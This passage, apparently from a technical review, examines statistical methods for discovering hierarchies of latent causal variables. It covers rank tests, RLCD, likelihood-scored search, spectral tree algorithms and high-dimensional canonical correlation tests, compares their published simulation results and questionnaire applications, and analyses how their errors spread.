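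Huang and colleagues score the output in three ways. The measured-cluster score is the share of true clusters of measured variables that the output reproduces exactly. The all-cluster score also includes clusters whose members are latent. The link error is the share of entries that differ between the true and estimated tables of links, excluding entries for pairs of measured variables. The table gives average scores for normal noise.

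| Graphs | Score | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hierarchies | Measured clusters | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| General hierarchies | All clusters | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| General hierarchies | Link error | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tree | Measured clusters | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tree | All clusters | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Tree | Link error | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Measurement model | All clusters | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
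| Measurement model | Link error | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 observations, the algorithm misses more than a quarter of the clusters in general hierarchies, and doubling the sample from 5,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.04 to the score. Results are slightly better with uniform noise, where the algorithm finds 88% of measured clusters and 76% of all clusters at the same sample size. Uniform noise also has a smaller variance, 1.33 compared with an average of 3.

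The link error makes the results look better than they are, because most possible links are absent from the true graph. The tree has 34 links. If each counts once in each direction, an output with no links would differ from the true graph in 68 of 649 entries, an error of only 0.10.

### The upper levels of the tree

The averages for the tree combine two very different success rates. Each of the tree's 11 latent variables has one cluster of children. Eight clusters contain measured variables and three contain latent variables. The scores of the competing algorithms confirm this count. For example, FOFC finds only measured clusters, and its all-cluster score at 10,000 observations is 0.63, or 8/11 of its measured-cluster score of 0.87.

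With 10,000 observations, the rank-based search finds 9.8 of the 11 clusters on average (0.89 × 11). All eight measured clusters are correct, so the search finds 1.8 of the three upper ones, or about 60%. The rates in the table are calculated the same way from the other averages. Huang and colleagues do not report these rates.

| N | Upper clusters correct, normal noise | Upper clusters correct, uniform noise |
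|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 38% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 60% |

The dip at 5,000 observations may be chance. If every run found the eight measured clusters, the all-cluster score could vary only between 0.73 and 1. With an average of 0.83, its standard deviation could then be at most about 0.13 unless there were very few runs. The published value is 0.16, so either there were only two or three runs or the value is a mistake. In both cases, the trend in the upper rate is uncertain.

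A run that recovers the complete tree has all three upper clusters correct, so the share of such runs cannot exceed the average share of correct upper clusters. With normal noise, therefore, at most 38% of runs with 5,000 observations and at most 60% of runs with 10,000 recovered the complete tree.

The same calculation does not work for the general hierarchies, because their averages combine graphs with different numbers of clusters at each level.

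### How strong the simulated links are

The simulations use ranges whose midpoints are 2.75 for the coefficients and 3 for the noise variances. With these values throughout the tree, the correlation between the root and one of its children is 0.94. Variances grow from parent to child, so noise makes up a smaller share of the variance lower in the tree. Correlations there are above 0.99, which means a measured variable is almost determined by its latent parent.

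Such links make the tests much easier than in the 18-variable example, where rejecting {L1, L4} with single surrogates requires about 1,040 observations for 80% power. For a comparable false pair in the simulated tree, the same formula gives fewer than ten. The approximation is inaccurate for samples that small, but 2,000 observations are clearly ample for typical coefficients.

Low power therefore probably does not explain most of the missing upper clusters, though it could matter in runs where weak links lie below two nearly identical latent variables. Testing at a fixed significance level would also break up some clusters no matter how large the sample is. The scoring may also contribute, because an output with a different root could be equivalent to the true tree but group the upper variables under different parents.

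Even 2,000 observations is a large sample for many questionnaires and psychological experiments. The simulations give no error rates for a few hundred observations with moderate correlations, where the calculations for the 18-variable example predict many false merges.

### Comparisons with other algorithms

Huang and colleagues compare their search with FOFC, the original GIN algorithm and Chow–Liu Recursive Grouping (CLRG). Their algorithm has the best average in almost every setting, but several comparisons violate a competitor's assumptions. None of the three competitors was designed for the general hierarchies. GIN also requires non-normal noise, so its results with normal noise are weak evidence of how well it works.

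The measurement model is a fair test for FOFC because it meets the algorithm's assumptions. With normal noise, FOFC recovered 38% of the clusters at 2,000 observations, 65% at 5,000 and all of them at 10,000. The rank-based search recovered 92% at 2,000 and all of them at 5,000. Both algorithms use covariances, so how an algorithm combines its tests can matter as much as the information available. FOFC improved as the sample grew, which suggests that many of its errors came from low power, since false rejections would not become rarer at a fixed significance level.

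With uniform noise, GIN is a serious competitor:

| Graph | Algorithm | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, measured clusters | Rank-based search | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tree, measured clusters | GIN | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Measurement model | Rank-based search | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Measurement model | GIN | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The advantage of rank tests is clearest at the smallest sample size, as expected for tests that need only covariances.

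CLRG recovered no clusters on the tree at 2,000 or 5,000 observations and only 13% at 10,000, although it was designed for trees. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the strict scoring, which counts a whole cluster as lost if one variable is misplaced. But every algorithm was scored this way, so the scoring does not fully explain the difference between them. The strong links could be part of the reason. For a link with a correlation of 0.999, the distance used by recursive grouping is only about 0.001, and a cutoff suited to weaker links might not separate variables that close.

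### RLCD with links between measured variables

Dong and colleagues tested RLCD on trees, measurement models and general graphs, all with links between measured variables. The graphs have 15 measured and 4 latent variables on average. The coefficients are drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, so most links are strong, but about one in 20 has a coefficient below 0.5 in absolute value, a range that Huang and colleagues exclude.

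In the table, the first figure is the F1 score for all links, and the second is the average number of wrong or missing links. Neither depends on the direction of the links. The averages come from three random seeds.

| Graphs | Algorithm | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | RLCD | 0.84, 6.9 | 0.92, 3.2 | 0.98, 0.7 |
| Trees | Earlier rank-based search | 0.58, 9.3 | 0.60, 9.0 | 0.60, 9.0 |
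| Measurement models | RLCD | 0.81, 4.6 | 0.88, 3.8 | 0.91, 2.9 |
| Measurement models | Earlier rank-based search | 0.52, 8.1 | 0.52, 7.7 | 0.53, 7.4 |
| General graphs | RLCD | 0.66, 27.1 | 0.72, 23.0 | 0.80, 21.4 |
| General graphs | Earlier rank-based search | 0.44, 28.1 | 0.45, 26.0 | 0.45, 26.0 |

An F1 of 0.66 means about one wrong or missing link for every correct one, and an F1 of 0.80 means about one for every two correct links. RLCD is nearly perfect on trees with 10,000 observations but still makes many errors on general graphs.

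The earlier search barely improves with more data because it cannot represent links between measured variables at any sample size. The experiment shows how much this limitation reduces accuracy, but not which algorithm is better on graphs that satisfy the assumptions of both.

The scoring is lenient towards outputs with too many latent variables. Latent variables have no fixed labels, so both studies use the best of all possible matchings between the estimated and true ones. If the output has too many, they use only the subset that matches best. An algorithm that splits one true cluster between two latent variables may therefore be penalized too little. The cluster scores of Huang and colleagues do not have this problem, since a split cluster does not count as correct.

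Dong and colleagues also consider what RLCD does when a graph violates its conditions, but they assume unlimited data and run no simulations. In one example, two latent variables have too few pure children and neighbours, so RLCD returns only links between measured variables. These links fit all the ranks but leave out the latent variables. In another, RLCD merges away a latent variable that the ranks cannot identify, but the rest of the graph is correct.

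In a third example, which violates the condition on colliders, the output wrongly consists of three separate groups. An analyst could notice that this contradicts the first skeleton, which connects all the variables. In a finite sample, however, a wrong test result could cause the same contradiction in a graph that meets the conditions.

### One personality questionnaire

Dong and colleagues also applied RLCD, with the ordinary rank test, to all 50 questions of the Big Five questionnaire, ten for each trait. RLCD put most questions about the same trait in the same cluster. It found latent variables that match conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion and openness, but none for neuroticism.

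One proposed explanation is that the statement "I often feel blue" may capture neuroticism so well that no latent variable is necessary. False rejections could equally have prevented the search from finding the cluster. The later analysis with MPRT did find latent variables for neuroticism, but from a smaller set of questions, so the choice of test or questions affects the conclusion.

A plausible psychological explanation is weak evidence for an individual link. In RLCD's output, conscientiousness affects answers to "I make people feel at ease". Dong and colleagues explain that conscientious people who want to be liked try to put others at ease, and that careless people do the same to stay in favour. This explanation would fit either a positive or a negative effect.

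### Five questionnaires and their scoring keys

*How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Its program, CausalBridge, names unlabelled variables by learning a causal graph from the data and combining it with the few known names. For questionnaires, it uses RLCD but replaces the first stage with best order score search (BOSS), which searches over orderings of the variables for the graph with the best overall score, then divides the questions into groups for the rank tests.

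Each questionnaire has a published scoring key, which assigns questions to traits or other latent variables. The table compares the discovered clusters with these keys. Purity is the share of a discovered cluster's questions that the key assigns to the cluster's best-matching latent variable, averaged over clusters.

| Questionnaire | Respondents | Latent variables in the key | Latent variables found | Questions under a latent variable | Purity |
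|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASS (depression, anxiety and stress) | 5,000 | 3 | 9 | 40 of 42 | 0.86 |
| HEXACO (personality) | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 64 of 240 | 0.80 |
| KIMS (mindfulness) | 521 | 4 | 11 | 29 of 39 | 0.88 |
| RIASEC (occupational interests) | 5,000 | 6 | 13 | 28 of 48 | 0.95 |
| World Values Survey | 5,000 | 7 | 12 | 21 of 21 | 0.53 |

The search found 70 latent variables, compared with 44 in the keys, but placed only 182 of the 390 questions under any of them. Of the other 208, 176 are in HEXACO, where Zhang and colleagues describe the rank tests as most conservative. The first stage may also contribute. The computation needed for the rank tests grows exponentially with the number of latent variables in a group, so the program makes BOSS stricter when a group would be too large. This could split questions about one trait into different groups, and the rank tests could not reunite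 them.

Small clusters can have high purity by chance. If each trait had the same number of questions, random groups of four from DASS, which has three traits, would have an average purity of about 0.6, and random pairs from RIASEC would average about 0.57. The observed values of 0.86 and 0.95 are well above these, so the clusters reflect the keys. Agreement is poor on the World Values Survey, where the key has about three questions per latent variable but the largest discovered cluster contains eight.

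DASS shows the more common pattern. Six of its nine clusters each contain questions about a single trait, and the other three mix anxiety with stress. The splits within traits could be real, since questions about trembling and breathlessness may share a cause that other anxiety questions do not. They could also come from false rejections, because Zhang and colleagues treated the answer codes as continuous. Comparing the clusters with a scoring key cannot show which explanation is right, because the key reflects how psychologists chose to group the questions and may leave out real subdivisions.

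CausalBridge named variables about as accurately with its discovered graphs as with the supplied ones, even where most of the discovered links were wrong. On six simulated robot arms, where the true graph is known, only 173 of the 672 links that BOSS found were among the 689 true ones. These data have no latent variables, so the result concerns BOSS and not the rank tests.

### Checks without a true graph

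An analyst can still test whether a result is stable by running the algorithm separately on two random halves of the respondents. Clusters that appear in only one half may be sampling errors. But agreement does not prove that a cluster is real, because discretisation or non-linearity can produce the same mistake in both halves.

A discovered graph implies that certain blocks are rank deficient, and a more specific check is to test those blocks on data from new respondents. Unlike refinement, this does not repeat the original tests on the same sample, but the new sample must be large enough to give the tests good power.

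Experiments can test the causal claims directly. If one latent variable causes the answers to five anxiety questions, a treatment that changes that variable should change all five answers in proportion to their loadings. A treatment may also affect other latent variables, so the result is easiest to interpret when the treatment affects few of them.

A simulation based on the real data can estimate the algorithm's error rate. The analyst fits coefficients to the discovered graph, generates new data with the same number of respondents and answer categories, and runs the search on the new data. If the search often fails to recover the graph that generated these data, its original output is unreliable. Frequent recovery is weaker evidence that the output is reliable, because the simulated data satisfy the model and the real data may not.

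## Methods that make fewer irreversible decisions

A false merge in the rank-based search is usually permanent, because refinement repeats the same test on the same data. Other methods are designed to avoid this by fitting the whole graph at once, by basing each decision on more of the data, or by limiting how many tests depend on earlier ones. All of them introduce new assumptions or drawbacks.

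### Fitting the whole hierarchy at once

The differentiable method of Prashant and colleagues gives every possible link a probability and adjusts all the probabilities together during training, so a link that seems unnecessary early on can return later. A bottom-up search, by contrast, removes a cluster's members from the active set as soon as it accepts the cluster.

The method trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two parts. The encoder estimates the noise terms behind each observation. The decoder rebuilds the observation from those terms, passing information only along the links of the current graph. Training minimises

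**−ELBO + λ₁·D + λ₂·Σp + λ₃·(Σ max(0, nᵢ(2 − cᵢ)))².**

- ELBO, the evidence lower bound, is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, averaged over graphs drawn from the link probabilities.
- D measures the dependence among the noise terms, which the model assumes are independent.
- Σp is the sum of the link probabilities, so this term favours graphs with few links.
- nᵢ is the number of children of latent variable i, and cᵢ is the number of its pure children. If L1 had three children but shared two of them with L2, it would add 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 to the last sum.

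The printed objective also includes a second copy of the ELBO term that keeps the estimated noise close to its assumed distribution. On simulated data, λ₃ rises from 0.001 to 10, so the requirement of two pure children is loose at first and strict by the end.

The analyst sets only the maximum number of latent variables. If each latent variable has two pure children, 18 measured variables allow at most nine latent variables in the lowest layer and four in the next. The last term is zero for a latent variable without children, so training can leave some latent variables unused.

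The method also assumes that all measured descendants of a latent variable are the same number of links below it. The 18-variable example violates this assumption because X1 is two links below M1 and X10 is three. The method could still match the correlations by removing the link between M1 and M2 and adding a common cause above them, but the example has no such common cause.

Prashant and colleagues extend the rank theorem to some nonlinear models by replacing the covariances between two sets of variables with derivatives. Each derivative measures how the expected value of a variable in one set changes with a variable in the other. They prove that the exact ranks of the resulting matrices determine the graph. However, training does not compute these ranks, and no theorem shows that it finds the right graph, even with unlimited data.

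The table compares the method with the rank-based search of Huang and colleagues on simulated data. The first number is the F1 score for links, and the second is the average number of wrong or missing links. Tanh and leaky ReLU are nonlinear functions that the simulation applies to a weighted sum of each variable's causes.

| Graphs | Function | Differentiable method | Rank-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
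| Trees | Leaky ReLU | 0.96, 0.67 | 0.65, 6.00 |
| Graphs with several paths | Leaky ReLU | 0.97, 0.67 | 0.72, 5.50 |
| Trees | Tanh | 0.95, 1.00 | 0.70, 4.50 |
| Graphs with several paths | Tanh | 0.95, 1.17 | 0.76, 4.50 |

On ten random graphs with 7 to 13 variables, the F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.65. These differences are large, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding sequential tests, because the rank-based search assumes linear relations and none of these data are linear. A sequential method for nonlinear hierarchies also did poorly, but it assumes that the measured variables determine the latent ones exactly, which is false here too. The results aren't broken down by sample size, so they don't show whether joint fitting helps when data are scarce.

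Joint fitting can get stuck in a local optimum, a graph that no small change improves even though a very different graph would fit better. Prashant and colleagues therefore train the model from ten random starting points and keep the result with the lowest loss. On images of handwritten digits, the method learned a graph with 62 latent variables, far more than in the simulations. But training never brought the pure-children penalty to zero, so the graph violates one of the conditions of the identification theorem.

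In a joint fit, all the parameters share one objective, so a wrong assumption about one part of the graph can distort the estimates elsewhere. In the rank-based search, by contrast, falsely merging L1 and L2 leaves the rest of the graph correct.

### Scoring graphs by likelihood

Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*, keep the linear model but replace the rank tests with a score. For each candidate graph, their algorithm finds the coefficients and noise variances that maximise

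**−(N/2)·(log det Σ + tr(Σ⁻¹S)),**

where S is the sample covariance matrix, Σ is the covariance matrix that the graph and its coefficients imply, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when Σ matches S. A graph with extra links can always fit at least as well, so the aim is to find the graph with the fewest free parameters among those that fit best.

The Latent variable Greedy Equivalence Search (LGES) algorithm starts with too many links and deletes them. For 18 measured variables, it starts with nine latent variables, all linked to one another and to every measured variable. It first deletes links between latent and measured variables, then links among the latent variables. LGES keeps a deletion if the log-likelihood per observation changes by no more than 0.25·log(N)/N.

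LGES finds the correct links and colliders in the limit of infinite data if measured variables in the true graph have only latent causes and every group of k latent parents has at least 2k measured pure children. The guarantee also requires a stronger version of rank faithfulness, which covers every equation that a graph can impose on the covariances.

These conditions exclude the upper levels of a hierarchy. M1 and M2 have no measured children, so LGES could at best find L1 to L6 and keep all 15 possible links among them. Deleting any of these links would be incorrect, because no two of the six variables are independent given any subset of the other four.

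The simulations used graphs that meet the conditions, with about 15 measured and 5 latent variables. The table gives the F1 score for links, with RLCD, FOFC and GIN for comparison.

| N | LGES | RLCD | FOFC | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

LGES's lead over RLCD shrinks from 0.27 at 100 observations to 0.06 as the sample grows. This would be expected if scoring helps mainly when individual tests are unreliable. But part of the lead may come from LGES's narrower assumptions, since RLCD also has to consider links between measured variables. When errors in edge direction are also counted, LGES and FOFC made about the same number of errors at 100 observations (20.9 and 20.8 per graph).

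LGES also did well when its assumptions did not hold. With 1,000 observations and uniform noise, its F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.75 for RLCD. With mildly nonlinear relations, LGES scored 0.71 and the next best method scored 0.65.

Dong and colleagues argue that a score is less prone to error propagation because it can check many constraints in one step and does not rely on the approximate distribution of a test statistic. For a single pair, however, a score differs little from the canonical correlation test, which is also a likelihood ratio and already checks 15 constraints at once when it tests {X1, X2} against the other 16 variables.

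Like the rank-based search, the published pseudocode joins overlapping accepted pairs without scoring the resulting cluster, so accepting {X3, X4} would still merge L1 and L2. Scoring the joined cluster would usually reveal the mistake. With 200 observations and sample correlations equal to the true ones, a likelihood ratio test of one latent parent for all six variables gives a statistic of about 77, compared with a threshold of 16.9. Either search could add this check before accepting a merge.

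The second phase is more careful because, in each round, it refits the model for every possible deletion of a link between latent variables and makes only the best one. But LGES has no step that restores a deleted link, so a wrong deletion is still permanent.

A comparison with exact search, which scores every possible graph, suggests that LGES loses little accuracy by searching greedily. With seven measured variables and 1,000 observations, exact search had an F1 score of 0.89 and LGES 0.88. Most of the errors therefore come from limited data rather than local optima, at least in graphs this small. Exact search took 1.5 hours per graph and LGES took 14 seconds. Eleven measured variables already allow about 2 × 10¹³ possible graphs, so this comparison is infeasible for large graphs.

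LGES does not require the number of latent variables in advance, but it does require a tolerance for how much a deletion may reduce the fit. The tolerance is the same however many free parameters the deletion removes, because that number is hard to calculate for graphs with latent variables. For example, making X1 and X2 depend on only one of the nine initial latent variables removes eight free parameters, and BIC would allow the fit to fall 16 times as much as LGES does. A strict tolerance helps prevent false merges but can make the search miss true clusters. In the simulations, however, the F1 score stayed between 0.78 and 0.82 as the tolerance varied from 0.0005 to 0.01.

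### Comparing large blocks in trees

If the graph is a tree, an algorithm can compare all the candidate merges and choose the best one, without a significance level. *Spectral neighbor joining for reconstruction of latent tree models* (Jaffe, Amsel and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to variables with a fixed number of states, such as the four bases of DNA. The affinity between two variables is a number between 0 and 1, equal to the product of the affinities of the edges on the path between them. For variables with two states, it equals the absolute correlation.

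A group of measured variables forms a complete branch of the tree exactly when the block of affinities between the group and all the other measured variables has rank 1. Sampling error gives every estimated block full rank, so spectral neighbour joining looks at the second singular value, which should be close to zero for a true branch. It starts with each variable in its own group and repeats two steps until three groups remain:

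1. For every pair of groups, compute the second singular value of the block between their union and the other variables.
2. Merge the pair with the smallest value.

If the variables in the 18-variable example had two states and the same correlations, the exact value would be 0 for {X1, X2}, 0.35 for {X1, X4} and 0.49 for {X1, X10}. The algorithm would err in its first step only if sampling error gave a false pair the smallest value of all 153 pairs. A rank-based search can go wrong more easily, because a false pair only has to pass its own test.

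Large blocks matter more at higher levels. Merging the children of L1 with those of L4 gives a value of 0.31 for the full block but only 0.07 for the single quartet {X1, X10} and {X4, X13}. Noise also grows with block size, which offsets part of this gain. The rank-based search uses equally large blocks, but Anandkumar and colleagues' algorithm uses quartets.

Neighbour joining also uses every measured variable, but like recursive grouping, it works with logarithmic distances, which magnify errors in weak correlations. Underestimating a correlation of 0.49 by 0.05 changes the distance by 0.11, but the same error in a correlation of 0.168 changes it by 0.35. Jaffe and colleagues cite a theorem that neighbour joining always succeeds if every distance is accurate to within half the shortest link. For links with a correlation of 0.7, that limit is 0.18. Their own condition for spectral neighbour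 joining is much less strict for trees with long paths.

In the first step of spectral neighbour joining on a random tree with 512 measured variables and 500 observations, the second singular value perfectly separated true siblings from other pairs, while the values that neighbour joining uses overlapped considerably between the two groups. In further simulations, spectral neighbour joining needed fewer observations than several competitors, including recursive grouping, when trees were large or had long branches. There is also a proven bound on the number of observations it needs under the Jukes–Cantor model of DNA evolution, in which all changes between bases are equally likely.

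Each merge is still permanent. The method also assumes that every latent variable has exactly three neighbours, so for 18 measured variables it always outputs 16 latent variables, whereas the true tree in the example has eight. An analyst could remove the extra ones by collapsing very short links, but would need to choose a cutoff, which brings back the problem of choosing a significance level.

### Splitting a tree from the top

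The algorithm in *Spectral Top-Down Recovery of Latent Tree Models* (Aizenbud, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) first splits the measured variables into two branches, a division that a bottom-up search decides last. It keeps splitting the branches until the pieces are small enough for another algorithm to handle, then joins the pieces back together.

For each split, the algorithm treats the affinities as the weights of links between measured variables. It forms the Laplacian matrix, which has the total weight of each variable's links on the diagonal and the negative of each link's weight elsewhere. It then computes the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue. Variables with negative entries in this vector form one group, and the rest form the other.

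In the 18-variable example, again with two-state variables, the Fiedler vector has one sign for X1 to X9 and the other for X10 to X18. The first split therefore separates the descendants of L1 to L3 from those of L4 to L6. This split uses all 153 correlations and doesn't require the algorithm to have found L1 to L6, so a false merge at the bottom cannot affect it. The eigenvalue of the Fiedler vector is 3.03 and the next eigenvalue is 3.67. Sampling errors large enough to close this gap could split the variables in the wrong place.

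A wrong split is permanent and can affect everything below it. If X1 went into the group with X10 to X18, no later step could reunite it with X2 and X3. Errors therefore still spread with this method, but in a different direction.

To join two pieces, the algorithm must find the link in each piece where the other attaches. The correct link divides its piece into two sets that are both complete branches of the full tree. The algorithm scores every link using the leading singular vectors of the block between the two pieces and chooses the link with the best score. An error in this choice can also give the wrong tree.

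Aizenbud and colleagues bound the number of observations needed under the Jukes–Cantor model. In simulations, the clearest advantage of splitting a tree from the top was speed. With 2,000 measured variables and 8,000 observations, the maximum likelihood program RAxML took more than five and a half hours. Running it only on pieces of at most 128 variables took about 21 minutes. The trees were about as accurate, so splitting did not reduce the number of errors in this comparison.

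### False discovery control

Another approach keeps the tests but controls their errors as a group. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, to a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and rejects the first k null hypotheses.

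In 2009, Junning Li and Jane Wang published a version of the PC algorithm that controls the false discovery rate of its links. It would not limit false merges in a hierarchy search, because those happen when a test fails to reject its null hypothesis.

In the first round of the 18-variable example, 135 of the 153 null hypotheses are false. If the tests reject nearly all of these, the procedure with q = 0.05 rejects p-values up to about 136 × 0.05/153 = 0.044. This threshold is close to an ordinary level of 0.05, so the search would make about as many false merges as before.

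Limiting the chance of even one false rejection would lead to more false acceptances. Dividing 0.05 by 153 gives a level of 0.0003, and with 200 observations even a level of 0.005 leads to about six false acceptances. Preventing false merges would require reversing the null hypothesis, so that the search accepts a cluster only if the data rule out a second canonical correlation above some limit. The analyst would have to choose that limit, and small samples would often be inconclusive.

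### Stability under resampling

An analyst can also repeat the search on many bootstrap resamples and count how often each cluster appears. The counts can show which parts of the graph depend on a few borderline tests, but resampling doesn't stop errors from spreading within a run.

The ordinary rank test rejects the true rank too often on such resamples. A resample contains the sampling error of the original data plus new error of about the same size, which doubles the typical test statistic for a true cluster. For {X1, X2} against the other 16 variables, a test at the 0.05 level would reject the true rank in about 64% of resamples, so real clusters would look unstable.

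Drawing half of the observations without replacement avoids this problem, because each half is itself a sample from the population. But half of a 200-observation dataset is only 100 observations, and at that size the search would falsely accept more than a fifth of the 54 pairs whose L parents share an M parent. Stability checks are therefore most useful when half the sample is large enough for the search.

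The published evaluations of the rank-based search and RLCD apparently use neither false discovery control nor resampling, so there is no direct evidence of how well these techniques work for latent hierarchies.

### Two stages of tests with interventions

An algorithm can also limit the spread of errors by running most of its tests without using the results of the others. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (Hou, Park and Li, 2026) does this with a two-stage procedure that requires an experiment on every measured variable. The paper applies the procedure to lung cancer cells, where the measured variables are the activity levels of genes and each experiment alters one gene.

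The experiments help to identify each variable's anterior set, which consists roughly of its causes and of variables connected to it through selection. These sets determine which variables to condition on when testing for a link, so the algorithm does not have to search through many possible conditioning sets. The algorithm has two stages and can run all the tests within a stage at the same time, so a wrong answer can affect later tests only by passing from the first stage to the second.

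With d measured variables, the procedure needs at most 2.5d² tests, and Hou and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee the right graph with fewer than d(d − 1)/2 tests. For 18 variables, these bounds are 810 and 153. In large samples, their procedure also limits the probability of making any false rejection, provided that the first stage has enough power. Low power in early tests remains a problem, as it does in the rank-based search.

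The output describes only the measured variables. In the 18-variable example, changing one measured variable would not affect any other. The procedure would correctly report that hidden causes connect all 153 pairs, but it would not find L1 to L6 or the variables above them. Extending the idea to a bottom-up hierarchy search would take at least one stage per level, because the surrogates at each level depend on the clusters below. Errors could spread across as many stages as there are levels.

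## Rank tests with thousands of variables

In the 18-variable example, the block for a pair of variables has 16 columns, one for each of the other measured variables. With 4,096 measured variables, as in one layer of some neural networks, the block has 4,094 columns, and the test has to estimate how the pair relates to all of those variables at once. The chi-square thresholds assume far more observations than variables, so they can fail even with a sample of 10,000.

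### A pair against 4,094 others

A squared canonical correlation is an R², the share of variance in a combination of one set's variables that a regression on the other set explains. With many predictors, R² can be high by chance. The 10,000 values of a variable form a vector, and subtracting the mean leaves it 9,999 dimensions to vary in. The 4,094 predictors span 4,094 of these. A vector in a random direction has, on average, 4,094/9,999 = 0.41 of its squared length in that span. The regression therefore appears to explain about 41% of the variance of a variable unrelated to every predictor.

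Bartlett's correction removes only part of this inflation. Suppose both members of the pair are unrelated to the other variables, so the true rank is 0. The test has 2 × 4,094 = 8,188 degrees of freedom, so the reference chi-square distribution has mean 8,188 and standard deviation 128. The corrected statistic averages about 8,377, so a test at the nominal 0.05 level rejects about 43% of the time. Without the correction, the statistic would average about 10,536 and the test would always reject.

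| N | Average R² of an unrelated variable | Average corrected statistic | Rejections at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 10,093 | Practically all |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 8,377 | 43% |
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 8,224 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 8,189 | 5% |

These figures are calculated for independent, normally distributed observations, not simulated. For such data, the statistic depends on two independent beta variables whose logarithms have known means and variances.

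The search usually tests for rank at most 1. By similar arithmetic, if {X1, X2} has a true rank of 1 and a strong first canonical correlation, the statistic averages about 4,187 instead of 4,093, and the test wrongly rejects about 27% of the time. If the tests were independent, about 18% of three-variable clusters would break up.

An analyst can correct the error rate for rank 0 by using the exact distribution of the largest squared canonical correlation, which *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (Johnstone, 2008) gives for normal data. When the two sets of variables are unrelated, this distribution depends only on the sample size and the number of variables in each set.

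A correct threshold does not restore the lost power. With 10,000 observations, a variable needs a canonical correlation of about 0.17 with the other 4,094 variables for the test to have 80% power. In a two-by-two block, a second canonical correlation of about 0.03 would be enough.

With 4,094 observations or fewer, the test fails completely because the columns can fit any variable perfectly. Every sample canonical correlation is then 1 (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2023, *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis*).

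### Two large sets

Near the top of a hierarchy, a latent variable may have thousands of measured descendants as surrogates, so both sides of a block can be large. Chance correlations are then much higher, because the analysis maximizes the correlation over all combinations of the variables on each side.

Wachter's law, from 1980, describes how high they get. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, write it in terms of the ratios c₁ = p/N and c₂ = q/N, which stay fixed as the sample grows. If the two sets are unrelated and normally distributed, the squared sample canonical correlations spread out between the limits

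d± = (√(c₁(1 − c₂)) ± √(c₂(1 − c₁)))².

When both ratios equal y, the two square roots are equal, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 4y(1 − y). Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, illustrate the law with 100 variables on one side, 150 on the other and 500 observations. The true canonical correlations are all zero, but the squared sample values range from about 0.01 to 0.75 by the formula.

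A real canonical correlation can be hidden among these chance values. Bao and colleagues prove that its sample value rises above the upper limit only if the squared population value exceeds

r_c = √(c₁c₂ / ((1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))),

which simplifies to **y/(1 − y)** for equal ratios. Otherwise, the sample value ends up at the same limit as for unrelated sets. The table applies both formulas to 2,048 variables on each side and gives correlations rather than their squares.

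| N | Upper limit of sample correlations between unrelated sets | Smallest visible population correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Correlations above the threshold can be detected, but their sample values are still too high. With 10,000 observations, a population correlation of 0.70 gives a sample correlation of about 0.85. An analyst can correct the estimate by solving Bao and colleagues' formula for this inflation for the population value.

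The weights of the canonical combinations are harder to recover. With 1,000 and 1,500 variables, 8,000 observations and a true correlation of 0.7, Bykhovskaya and Gorin calculate that the estimated combinations are about 25 and 28 degrees from the true ones. A simulation with very heavy-tailed noise gave similar angles, about 26 and 30 degrees.

The classical test also fails for two large sets. With 2,048 variables on each side and 10,000 observations, the corrected statistic for unrelated sets averages about 16 standard deviations above the chi-square mean, so the test always rejects. With a million observations, its false-positive rate is correct, but a single nonzero canonical correlation would have to be about 0.085 for the test to detect it with 80% power, because the statistic also adds up the noise in all the others.

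### Tests based on the largest correlation

*Adaptable Regularized CCA Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (Li, 2026) explains that tests combining all the canonical correlations work best when the dependence is spread over many of them, while a test of only the largest works best when the dependence is concentrated in a few.

Johnstone gives a threshold for the largest canonical correlation. The analyst takes its square θ, computes log(θ/(1 − θ)), subtracts a centring value and divides by a scale, both of which depend only on N, p and q. If the two sets of variables are unrelated, the result approximately follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes the largest eigenvalue of many kinds of random matrix. The test rejects at the 0.05 level when the result exceeds 0.98.

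The approximation works well even for small sets. In 10,000 simulated draws, the test rejected 4.7% of the time with 50 variables on each side and 150 observations. With two variables on each side and six observations, it rejected 3.4% of the time.

However, Johnstone's test has a null hypothesis of rank 0, so it detects dependence but does not test whether a higher rank is correct. All the measured variables in the 18-variable example are correlated, so rejecting rank 0 would not show whether X1 and X4 have the same parent.

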